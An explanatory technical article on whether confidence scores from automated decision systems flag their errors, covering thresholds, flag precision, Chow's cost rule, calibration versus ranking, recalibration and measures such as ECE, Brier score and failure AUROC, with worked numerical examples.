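# Can confidence scores flag the errors of automated decision systems? The evidence, and how to test a score against ground truth

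## Confidence scores, thresholds and what it means to flag an error

A confidence score is a number that an automated system attaches to a decision and that should rise with the chance that the decision is correct. Such systems screen card payments, compare faces with passport photographs, read scans and remove abusive comments, usually making too many decisions for staff to check by hand. The operator therefore picks a threshold. A decision that scores at or above the threshold is accepted without review, and one that scores below it is flagged as possibly wrong and sent to a person. This saves work safely only if errors are concentrated below the threshold. To find out whether they are, the operator has to compare the scores with ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the system.

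The idea dates back to at least 1970, according to work cited by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They divide a system into a predictor, which produces the answer, and a rejector, which releases or withholds it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, list the parts as a classifier, a function that scores its confidence, and a threshold. They call an error that gets past the threshold a "silent" failure.

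### Where the number comes from

A classifier assigns a case, such as a payment or an X-ray, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers first compute a probability for each class. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, computes a weighted sum of the case's features, using weights fitted to labelled examples, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Neural networks usually end with a similar step.

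A random forest's score is the average of the outputs of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of the data, and is close to a share of votes. *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains why averaging tends to keep scores away from 0 and 1. A forest can output 0 only if every tree outputs 0, so any noise among the trees raises the average above 0, and in the same way lowers it from 1. In the page's example, the forest's scores cluster around 0.2 and 0.9 and very rarely come near either end. On the same data, naive Bayes (a method that treats the features as independent of one another) pushes its scores towards 0 and 1. A very high threshold would therefore accept many naive Bayes decisions and few of the forest's, even if the forest made fewer mistakes.

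Face and fingerprint systems turn each image into a mathematical template and compute a similarity score for two templates, according to *A Tale of Two Errors* from NIST, the US standards institute, which tests such software. A phone unlocks when the score clears a threshold. Fraud tools often output a risk score instead. The scale in *Transaction risk prevention*, part of the documentation of the large payments company Stripe, runs from 0 to 99, with 65 and above counting as elevated risk and 75 and above as high. Stripe does not present a score of 68 as a 68% chance of fraud.

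A language model can also write a percentage next to its answer as a confidence score. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small open model do this on a test set of 10,705 answers. The percentages took only 8 distinct values, which leaves very few places to put a threshold.

### From a score to confidence in the decision

With two classes, the system usually outputs one number, *s*, the probability that the case has the property sought, such as fraud or cancer. A decision that it does is a positive call. A low *s* is easy to misread as low confidence. A payment with *s* = 0.03 gets the decision "not fraud", and if the probability is sound that decision has a 97% chance of being right. So the confidence in a positive call is *s*, and the confidence in a negative one is 1 − *s*. If the system makes the positive call whenever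 *s* is at least 0.5, it always picks the likelier class, and

confidence = max(*s*, 1 − *s*),

which runs from 0.5 to 1. A threshold of 0.90 on this confidence flags every case with *s* between 0.10 and 0.90. With more than two classes the same rule takes the largest class probability, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) does.

The formula max(*s*, 1 − *s*) depends on that cut at 0.5. A fraud team that worries more about missing fraud than about annoying customers may call a payment fraudulent (the positive call) whenever *s* is at least 0.2. A payment with *s* = 0.3 then gets a positive call with a 30% chance of being right, but the formula gives 0.7, the confidence in the opposite decision. In that setting, the operator should use *s* for positive calls and 1 − *s* for negative ones.

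Even with the cut at 0.5, converting the score *s* to a confidence pools positive and negative calls, so a confidence of 0.8 covers both *s* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.2. If the system is right on 70% of these positive calls and 90% of the negative ones, and the two groups are equally large, the pooled accuracy is 80% and the confidence looks perfectly calibrated. Anyone who cares about positive calls has to check them separately.

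This arithmetic doesn't apply to a raw similarity score. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), lists the scores that four algorithms gave to photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two recent algorithms gave scores of 6803.72 and 0.4118, and both were strong matches. Two algorithms from 2014 gave 2521 and 0.562, and both failed. The algorithm that gave 2521 had a false match rate of 0.48 at that score, so nearly half of all comparisons between different people would have scored at least that high.

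Scores on the same scale can still mean different things. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, studied six models that score how similar two sentences are, using the same mathematical measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the pairs that scored near 0.8 at 0.763 on average for one model and at 0.189 for another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the test pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. Yet the six models ranked the pairs almost equally well. Such scores are meaningful only as a ranking, and *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) makes the same point about scores for forensic evidence, where only the rank order has meaning until someone converts the scores. The conversion needs labelled data. *FairCal* (2021) describes the standard method for faces, which uses a separate calibration set to fit an increasing curve from similarity to the probability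 of a match.

The false match rate is different from the probability that a given match is wrong. NIST suggests that one false match in 10,000 might be a good setting for unlocking a phone. In a search of a database of a million people, treated as a million separate comparisons, the same setting would produce about 100 false matches and at most one true match. The chance that a given match is right depends on how many of the comparisons involve the same person, and a similarity score doesn't include that information.

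Vendors' descriptions can encourage readers to mistake a similarity score for a probability. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, about the face-matching service of Amazon's cloud business, defines its similarity score as a measure of how likely two faces are to belong to the same person and expresses it as a percentage. It also correctly warns that even a score of 99% does not guarantee a match.

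### Two things people call a flag

In ordinary speech, a fraud system "flags" a payment when it classifies the payment as fraudulent, which it may do with high confidence. In error detection, a flag marks a decision, positive or negative, as possibly wrong because confidence in it is low. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe a product that flags in this second sense by sending predictions to human reviewers when confidence falls below a threshold. It can instead pick predictions for review at random.

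Stripe's scale shows how the two get mixed up. By default, the company blocks payments that score 75 or more, which is a positive call. It lets payments from 65 to 74 through, though merchants on some plans can send these to a review queue. A payment at 76 is about as close a call as one at 74, but the queue covers only payments below the threshold. Reviewers who work through it will find fraud that the system would have missed, but not honest customers whom it blocked.

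Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the two senses directly in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, using models that detect toxic comments. One strategy sent reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity probability *p*. The other sent those with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = 0.5 and gives the same order as ranking comments from lowest to highest max(*p*, 1 − *p*). With simulated reviewers who never erred, reviewing the uncertain comments gave the better combined system at every review capacity they tried. But when reviewers could take a large share of the comments, they found more errors per review under the toxicity strategy. The researchers think this is probably because the models wrongly labelled comments toxic more often than they wrongly labelled them non-toxic.

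"True positive" and "false negative" can also refer to either task. If a model passes a toxic comment with low confidence, the decision is a false negative for toxicity detection and a true positive for error detection. From here on, "flag" means only to mark a decision as low-confidence.

A flag of this kind can also have more than one cause. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the classes overlap or the model cannot represent the boundary between them, from novel cases, which look unlike anything in the training data. A confidence of max(*s*, 1 − *s*) reflects ambiguity but does not measure distance from the training data, so a novel case can get a high score.

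### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, and a full check against ground truth finds 500 of them wrong. The operator sets the threshold at 0.90, and 1,500 decisions score below it.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score below 0.90) | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Accepted (0.90 or above) | 200 | 8,300 | 8,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of all cases that the system accepts (85% here). Flag precision is the share of flagged cases that are wrong (300 of 1,500, or 20%). The error capture rate is the share of all errors that the system flags (300 of 500, or 60%). Selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases (200 of 8,500, or 2.35%).

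The proper comparison for a flag precision of 20% is with reviewing at random. A random 1,500 cases would have contained about 75 errors, or 5%, so reviewers found four times as many errors by using the score. Four out of five reviews still confirmed a decision that was already right, but there were only 500 errors to find, so even a perfect score that sent 1,500 cases to review would have had a flag precision of 33%.

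Kivlichan and colleagues call flag precision "review efficiency" and show how it affects accuracy after review. If reviewers correct every error they see, accuracy after review equals the original accuracy plus the share of decisions reviewed times flag precision, which here is 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.98. Reviewing the same share at random would give 0.9575. Real reviewers miss some errors, so 0.98 is the upper limit.

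All four rates change with the threshold. Raising it normally catches more errors but also sends more decisions to review, so the right threshold depends on how much harm an error does and how much work a review takes.

### Calibration and ranking

So far the example has used the scores only to sort cases into two piles. The scores are also numbers, and people read them. Suppose the mean confidence among the 8,500 accepted cases is 0.99. Taken at face value, that implies an error rate of 1%, or 85 errors. There were 200. The system is overconfident, and its calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, is off by a factor of more than two in the error rate. (Strictly, calibration requires agreement at every level of the score: of cases scored 0.8, about 80% should be right. A matching average is a weaker condition.)

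The same scores had nonetheless put 60% of the errors into 15% of the cases. This reflects their ranking, which is how well they place correct decisions above wrong ones, whatever their values. Scores can also be perfectly calibrated without ranking decisions at all. If all 10,000 decisions had a score of 0.95, calibration would be perfect because 95% of them are right, but any threshold would either accept every case or flag every case. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant score of 0.6.

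Nearly constant scores do occur in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports datasets on which a model's right and wrong answers received much the same confidence. In the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch, the percentages the model wrote for itself differed from observed accuracy by 0.07 on average. The scores from a small classifier that the researchers trained to read the model's internal state differed by 0.22, so the written percentages were much better calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the written percentages led to nearly every answer being accepted, and accepted answers were 82% correct, compared with 80% for all answers. The answers accepted using the classifier were 95% correct and included 76% of all the right answers. The experiment used one two-billion-parameter model, and about 98% of the answers were to questions from a single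 reading-comprehension dataset, so the figures may well differ elsewhere.

When confidence scores are only moderately good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, reducing the error rate can mean withholding many correct answers, even if the scores are well calibrated. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, with scores that separate right from wrong about as well as those in published experiments. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

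An operator can also repair inaccurate confidence numbers more easily than poor ranking. Given enough cases with ground truth, an operator can fit an increasing curve that adjusts the scores to match observed accuracy. Tacheny's curves cut the average gap for one model from 0.354 to below 0.02. But an increasing curve keeps the cases in the same order, apart from some ties, so better ranking requires a different score. In the example, the curve might lower the average score of the accepted cases from 0.99 to about 0.976. If the operator adjusts the threshold by the same curve, the same 8,500 cases pass, with the same 200 errors among them.

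### Which kind of reliable

A vendor that calls its confidence scores reliable could mean any of these properties, and the example system has only some of them. A manager whose team can review 1,500 decisions a month, and who always sends them the 1,500 with the lowest scores, needs good ranking, but the exact scores don't matter. An insurer that sets aside money according to stated confidence needs calibration, and here it would have reserved for 85 errors and paid for 200. Someone answerable for every error will look at the capture rate, which shows that two in five errors were not flagged.

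Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous if it doesn't specify the denominator, as in a contract that allows "no more than 2% undetected errors". Traub and colleagues distinguish selective risk, which divides undetected errors by accepted cases, from what they call generalized risk, which divides them by all cases. The 200 undetected errors are 2.35% of the 8,500 accepted decisions and exactly 2% of the 10,000 processed, so the system breaches the contract if the limit applies to selective risk but meets it if the limit applies to generalized risk.

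## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

The 0.90 threshold in the example was arbitrary. An operator who can assign costs to reviews and errors can calculate a better one. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the lowest-cost policy for machines that read printed characters, some of which were too damaged to identify. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023), in *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification*, trace the version with explicit costs for errors and withheld decisions to a 1970 paper by Chow.

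### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the probability that a decision is correct, *e* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. Accepting the decision costs (1 − *p*)*e* on average. Reviewing it costs *r*, provided the reviewer always finds the right answer. Accepting is therefore no dearer than reviewing when (1 − *p*)*e* ≤ *r*, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ 1 − *r*/*e*.

If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. Accepting a decision that is 97% likely to be right costs 3 on average, which is less than a review. Accepting one that is 90% likely to be right costs 10, which is more. Because the rule gives the option with the lower expected cost in every case, no other policy using the same information has a lower expected cost overall.

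At these prices, the example system's 500 errors cost 50,000 if the operator reviews nothing. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions also costs 50,000, because the error rate happens to equal *r*/*e*. With the threshold at 0.90, the operator pays 7,500 for reviews and 20,000 for the 200 errors that get through. The total is 27,500, so using the scores saves 22,500. With a perfect score, the operator would review only the 500 wrong decisions, at a cost of 2,500.

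The derivation treats *p* as the true probability of being right, but a confidence score only estimates it. The example system is overconfident, so a decision that scores 0.95 might be right only 90% of the time and belong in review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An operator who wants to set a threshold from costs therefore needs calibrated scores. The alternative is to check a sample of decisions against ground truth and use statistical methods to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate.

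The rule also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they get a share *q* of cases wrong, a review costs *r* + *qe* on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − *r*/*e* − *q*. With *q* = 0.03 it would be 0.92. This formula still assumes that reviewers are equally reliable on every case, but a blurred scan that is hard for the software to classify may well be hard for a radiologist too. Pugnana and Ruggieri point to a separate line of research, often called learning to defer, in which the system's training accounts for how well its reviewers perform.

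Missing a fraud and blocking an honest customer rarely cost the same, so the operator usually needs two thresholds on *s*, the probability of fraud. Suppose a missed fraud costs 500, a wrongly blocked payment costs 50 and a review costs 5. By Chow's argument, the operator should block a payment automatically when (1 − *s*) × 50 ≤ 5, which means *s* is at least 0.90, and let it through when *s* × 500 ≤ 5, which means *s* is at most 0.01. A person reviews the payments in between.

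Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study this arrangement with a fixed number of reviews, calibrated scores and a perfect reviewer. Reviewing a case with score *s* corrects an error with probability min(*s*, 1 − *s*), so to maximise accuracy, the reviews should go to the cases with scores nearest 0.5. Muric and Minton instead maximise the expected number of true positives. By their own formula, this number doesn't depend on the upper threshold, because a fraud counts as found whether the system or a reviewer finds it. The upper threshold matters only if the objective also penalises false positives.

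### The best any score could do

A perfect score would rank every correct decision above every wrong one. If the system gets a share *a* of its decisions right, the operator could then accept any share of cases up to *a* without accepting an error. If the operator accepts a larger share *c* (the coverage), some of the accepted decisions must be wrong, and accuracy among accepted cases can be at most *a*/*c*. Rabanser and Papernot call this the perfect-ordering upper bound in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025).

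In the 10,000-decision example *a* is 0.95, so at 85% coverage the accepted decisions could all have been right. In fact 97.65% were, 2.35 percentage points short of the bound. Accepting cases at random would have given 95%, so using the score gave a little over half of the possible improvement. If a manager insists on accepting 98% of cases, the bound limits accuracy on those cases to 96.9%, however good the score.

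The bound assumes knowledge of which decisions were wrong, but for some cases the input lacks the information that would reveal the error. Suppose the system is certain to be right on 8,000 of the cases and has a 75% chance of being right on each of the other 2,000, with nothing in the input to show which of those decisions are wrong. That makes 500 errors, as before. The best possible policy uses all 1,500 reviews on the 2,000 doubtful cases, catches about 375 errors and misses 125. The actual score missed 200. So of the 2.35-point gap, no score could have removed about 1.47 points, and poor ranking caused the other 0.88. The table of flagged and accepted decisions would look the same if better ranking could have removed the whole gap.

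### Where the shortfall comes from

Rabanser and Papernot divide the possible causes more finely:

- **Label noise.** The input doesn't settle the right answer, so even the best conceivable classifier would sometimes be wrong.
- **Limits of the model.** The classifier makes worse decisions than the input allows, perhaps because it is too simple.
- **Ranking error.** The score accepts some cases that are less likely to be right than cases it flags. The size of this term is the average probability of being right among the best possible selection of cases, minus the average among those actually accepted.
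- **Sampling noise.** A test on *n* cases gives an estimate of the gap that varies by chance, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.
- **Shift and other practical faults.** Training may stop short of the best model, or the cases in use may differ from the training cases.

Under their theorem, the gap is at most the sum of these terms. But the printed formula for the limits of the model is flawed. It compares the chance that the decision is right with the chance that the case is positive, so a certain and correct negative call counts as a maximal error and a wrong positive call counts as none. If a classifier calls every case positive when only 10% are, and nothing distinguishes the cases, the printed terms add up to 0.1 while the gap at 10% coverage is 0.9. The theorem works if the term instead measures how far the decision falls short of the best available one. With that repair,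 however, label noise and model limits together equal the whole error rate among accepted cases, even before ranking error is added. The sum is therefore an upper limit on the gap and does not show how much each cause contributes. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that the terms interact and that attributing the gap to one of them is hard.

Rabanser and Papernot varied one cause at a time in their experiments. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, they raised the noise in four steps until the crescents overlapped, and accuracy fell further below the bound at each step. Replacing a small neural network with logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, also widened the gap. For real data, they measured the area between the bound and the actual accuracy, which is the gap averaged over all levels of coverage. An earlier version of the study, in Rabanser's thesis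 *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reports an area of 0.086 for a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and areas of 0.033 and 0.031 for two larger networks.

They found the same pattern in a language model, Google's Gemma 3, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The area was 0.107 for the version with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the one with 12 billion. The larger model's area was smaller because it made fewer errors, and its confidence was no better at picking them out. A score with no information about errors leaves an area of *a* ln(1/*a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy. That comes to 0.308 for the smaller model, which was 59.6% accurate, and 0.219 for the larger, which was 74.5% accurate. The measured areas are 35% and 37% of those figures. On a second test, ARC-Challenge, both models come out at about 35%.

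Noise had a much larger effect. When the researchers split the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers, the smaller model's area was 0.018 on the quarter with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. The area for an uninformative score cannot exceed 0.368 at any accuracy, so the confidence scores were close to useless on that last quarter. Disagreement is a rough measure of label noise, since people and models also disagree about questions that are merely difficult, and the model's limits may explain some of this effect.

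To test the effects of distribution shift, the researchers ran a photograph classifier on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, and a cancer detector on slides from a hospital system that had supplied none of its training data. The gap widened as the corruption got worse, and it was also wider on the new hospital system's slides. Under these conditions, low scores no longer isolate the difficult cases, which is a problem for operators who rely on the review queue to catch unfamiliar ones.

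One of their experiments is also a practical test for ranking error. They trained a second, small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features, using cases held out from training. If the second network predicts mistakes better than the confidence score does, the features contain usable information that the score doesn't reflect. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, the second network did almost no better than the score as training went on. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, it did considerably better. When the second network does no better, that is weaker evidence that the score reflects all the usable information, since a different network or different features might have done better.

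### What rescaling cannot do

The standard remedies for bad confidence numbers leave the classifier alone and adjust its output. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve,

new score = 1/(1 + exp(*ws* + *b*)),

choosing *w* and *b* to match the outcomes of labelled cases. Temperature scaling works on the raw class scores *z* that a neural network computes before turning them into probabilities. It divides all of them by one number *T*, the temperature, so that the probability of class *k* becomes

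exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers the confidence without changing which class has the highest probability. Adjusting this single number can improve calibration a lot. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 6.28% to 1.99% for one network on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for another.

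Neither adjustment can improve ranking if it acts as a strictly increasing function of the confidence score. For such a function *f*, *f*(*x*) < *f*(*y*) exactly when *x* < *y*, so cases keep their order and ties remain ties. The 1,500 lowest-scoring cases are therefore the same 1,500 as before. For any threshold *t*, the cases with a score of at least *t* are exactly those with a rescaled score of at least *f*(*t*), so every coverage that was available before is still available, with the same accepted cases and the same errors among them.

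An operator who keeps the threshold at 0.90 after recalibration can easily miss this. If recalibration lowers an overconfident system's scores, more cases fall below 0.90 and go to reviewers, so fewer errors get through. Raising the threshold on the old scores would have had the same result. Measures that mix calibration with ranking, such as the Brier score, can also improve when the order of the cases hasn't changed.

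The thesis's figures for CIFAR-100 show that the order of the confidence scores and their calibration have little effect on each other. The ensemble in the last column averages five separately trained networks.

| Network | Measure | Original scores | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Gap area | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
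| ResNet-18 | Gap area | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap area | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter. Better ranking may not account for all of that reduction, because ensembles usually make better decisions too, which shrinks the area even if the ranking doesn't improve.

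### When recalibration does help selection

Some researchers have nonetheless found that recalibration improves selection. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only methods that are increasing functions of the confidence score, and several common methods are not.

Temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes, in which the first case has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 and the second has 0, −0.1 and −3. At *T* = 1, the first case has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At *T* = 3, the second does, 0.428 against 0.411. In the first case, both other classes score well below the winning class, and a higher temperature raises their probabilities relative to the winner's. In the second, one of the other classes was already almost level with the winner, so its relative probability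 has little room to rise. The order can't change with two classes, because confidence then depends only on the difference between the two raw scores.

Researchers disagree about how much these swaps matter. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) fitted temperatures for 523 ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 images and tested them on another 45,000. Temperature scaling improved ranking for some models, but these were not always the models whose calibration it improved. Rabanser and Papernot accept that small gains occur but argue that swaps affect a vanishingly small subset of inputs, because any two cases change places only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak because, although each pair may have just one crossing point, a move from *T* = 1 to *T* = 3 passes the crossing points of every pair that has one in between. Their measurements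 are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, the gap changed by at most 0.001.

In two-class systems, the effect of rescaling depends on whether the operator rescales *s* or the confidence, max(*s*, 1 − *s*). The system in the earlier case is right on 70% of its positive calls at *s* = 0.8 and 90% of its negative calls at *s* = 0.2. Both groups have a confidence of 0.8, so confidence can't separate them. A calibration curve fitted to *s* would move 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.1. This curve is strictly increasing in *s*, but it changes the confidences to 0.7 and 0.9, so the less reliable positive calls go to review first. A curve fitted to max(*s*, 1 − *s*) would leave the two groups tied.

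The same approach works with any feature of the case that affects reliability. Suppose a score of 0.85 on scans from one machine means 92% accuracy, while 0.90 on scans from an older machine means 80%. A separate calibration curve for each machine ranks the first group above the second, which no single curve could do. The classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained on a language model's internal state goes further and replaces the score altogether. But more flexibility is not always better. The thesis recommended some binning methods, which give all cases within a range of scores the same value, and vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately. The later paper warns against both, because binning erases the order within each bin and vector scaling made ranking worse in experiments that Rabanser and Papernot cite.

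Other methods train a selector, a model that decides which cases to accept, to improve calibration. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) keeps the classifier fixed and trains the selector to accept cases whose stated confidence can be trusted. Across several image tasks and a lung-cancer risk task, this cut calibration error among accepted cases by 18–25% compared with standard methods. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) fits the selector and the recalibration together. The paper proves that in a simple model with outliers, neither selection nor temperature scaling alone can remove all of the calibration error, because the outliers need a different temperature from the other cases. Combining them removes it all, because the selector rejects the outliers and the temperature is fitted to the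 rest.

But a selector of this kind will accept a decision with a 30% chance of being right, as long as its stated confidence is 30%. Zollo and colleagues tested theirs on RxRx1, a collection of cell images in which the task is to identify one of 1,139 genetic treatments. Averaged over coverages from 50% to 100%, the joint method had a calibration error of 0.039, compared with 0.071 for simply rejecting the least confident cases. Its accuracy was also lower, at 21.8% compared with 35.3%. Accuracy with no selection was 27.4%, so the decisions the joint method rejected were right more often than those it accepted. On a set of corrupted photographs, the joint method raised accuracy from 43.8% to 50.0%, but rejecting the least confident cases raised it to 55.3%. An operator who wants to catch errors therefore needs to know what a "selective" method was trained to optimise.

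### When prevalence changes

Calibration can also fail when the system stays the same but the mix of cases changes. Suppose a vendor calibrates a fraud detector on a sample in which half the payments are fraudulent, and a bank uses it where 5% are. The detector's scores can be miscalibrated at the bank even if fraudulent payments look the same in both places and so do honest ones.

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for a particular payment are the overall odds of fraud multiplied by a factor for the evidence in that payment, and this factor is the same at the bank as in the vendor's sample. In the vendor's sample the overall odds were 1, and a score of 0.90 means odds of 9, so the factor is 9. At the bank the overall odds are 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The odds for a payment with this score are therefore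 9/19, a probability of 9/28, or about 0.32.

A payment that the system calls fraudulent with 90% confidence is thus more likely to be honest than fraudulent. The system's "honest" calls, however, have become more reliable. A score of 0.10 used to mean a 90% chance that the payment was honest, but at the bank it means a 99.4% chance. The system still reports a confidence of 0.90 for both calls, so a threshold of 0.90 accepts both.

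If the bank knows its own fraud rate, it can correct every score with the same formula. The correction is strictly increasing in *s*, so it keeps payments in the same order from least to most likely fraudulent. It changes their order by confidence, because positive calls lose confidence and negative calls gain it. With a review cost of 5 and a cost of 100 for either kind of error, Chow's rule on the vendor's data accepts negative calls up to *s* = 0.05 and positive calls from *s* = 0.95. At the bank, the same costs move these limits to 0.50 and 0.997 on the vendor's scale, so none of the system's negative calls need review, but almost all of its positive calls do. If the fraudsters have also changed their methods, the evidence factors are different too, and the bank can't correct the scores from the fraud rate alone.

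## How error flagging is measured

Ten decisions are enough to work through the usual measures by hand, though far too few to judge a real system. Suppose a system gives them confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, and the second, eighth and tenth turn out to be wrong. Accuracy is 0.70 and mean confidence is 0.824, so the system is overconfident. Two of the three errors have scores among the three lowest, but the other has the second-highest score, so ranking by confidence only partly separates the errors from the correct decisions.

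### Measures of calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, an analyst sorts the cases into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Calibrated scores give points on the diagonal, and overconfident scores give points below it. If the ten cases are split into two bins of five, the upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.948 and an accuracy of 0.80. The lower bin has a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, so both points fall below the diagonal.

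Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (bin's share of cases) × |bin's accuracy − bin's mean confidence|.

With two bins, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.148 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.124. But the ECE for the same ten decisions depends heavily on the bins. Ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1 give 0.274 if a confidence on a boundary, such as 0.90, goes into the upper bin, and 0.214 if it goes into the lower one. With a separate bin for each decision, the ECE is 0.32.

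The choice of bins can make ECE too low or too high. A wide bin can hide miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident cases within it cancel out. A bin with few cases can show a gap by chance alone. Suppose a bin holds 20 cases, each with a stated confidence of 0.90 and a true 90% chance of being right. Calibration is perfect, but the share that turns out right will differ from 0.90 by about 0.05 on average. With 2,000 cases, the average gap would be about 0.005. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

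Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating scores whose true calibration they knew. With 200 cases and 15 bins of equal width, the most popular number of bins in research, the simulation showed large calibration errors for a perfectly calibrated model. The bias was worst for such models, so an operator with a small test set could easily reject a system whose scores are well calibrated. Bins with equal numbers of cases did better than bins of equal width. The researchers' own method adds equal-count bins until another would make accuracy fall from one bin to the next. They also tested whether each measure picked the right recalibration method for ten image classifiers, judged against a more careful estimate of the true error. Standard ECE picked the right method for three classifiers, and the new measure did so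 for seven.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. It fits a recalibration curve on part of the data, then uses the curve on the rest only to predict whether each confidence is too high or too low. If the curve lies below the stated confidence, the case contributes its confidence minus its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the curve lies above, the case contributes its outcome minus its confidence. The estimate is the average contribution. Wrong predictions about direction lower the expected result, so this estimate tends to be too low, whereas standard ECE tends to be too high. Computing both gives an operator a rough idea of the range.

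### The Brier score and the constant forecaster

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. It needs no bins, and lower is better. The score for the ten cases is 0.197, and almost half of that comes from the second decision, which was wrong at a confidence of 0.97.

Murphy's decomposition, which dates from 1973, splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

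Reliability is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and its mean confidence, so a high value is bad, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, which is high when some bins are much more accurate than others. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the overall accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the confidence scores. With two bins, the ten cases give 0.016 − 0.010 + 0.21 = 0.216. This differs from the 0.197 above because the equation is exact only when all the cases in a bin have the same confidence.

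Suppose the system instead gives every decision a confidence of 0.70, its average accuracy. Calibration is then perfect, with ECE and reliability both at zero. But resolution is also zero, and as with any constant score, a threshold can only accept every case or flag every case. Anyone choosing between the two sets of scores by ECE would pick the useless one. The constant score's Brier score is 0.21, only slightly worse than the original scores' Brier score.

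In a larger test, Alves and Vermeersch compared several confidence scores for a language model's answers, 81% of which were right. A constant score equal to the average accuracy and a classifier they trained on the model's internal state both had a Brier score of 0.16, although only the classifier could help separate right answers from wrong ones. The classifier had the best resolution of any method, 0.064, but its poor reliability of 0.07 offset this. Platt scaling then reduced its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, the lowest of any method, without changing how it ranked the answers.

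Before recalibration, Laya, a model built to output a probability instead of text, had one of the two best Brier scores, 0.13. Yet if accepted answers had to be 95% correct, an operator could accept only 0.2% of answers using Laya's scores, compared with 62.1% using the classifier's. Operators should therefore recalibrate all the scores before comparing them by Brier score.

### Measures of ranking

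Failure AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, with errors as the class to detect) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a constant score. The ten cases include seven correct decisions and three errors, which make 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. One correct decision scores above the error at 0.97, six score above the error at 0.70, and all seven score above the error at 0.55. The correct decision therefore scores higher in 14 of the 21 pairs, which gives a failure AUROC of 0.67.

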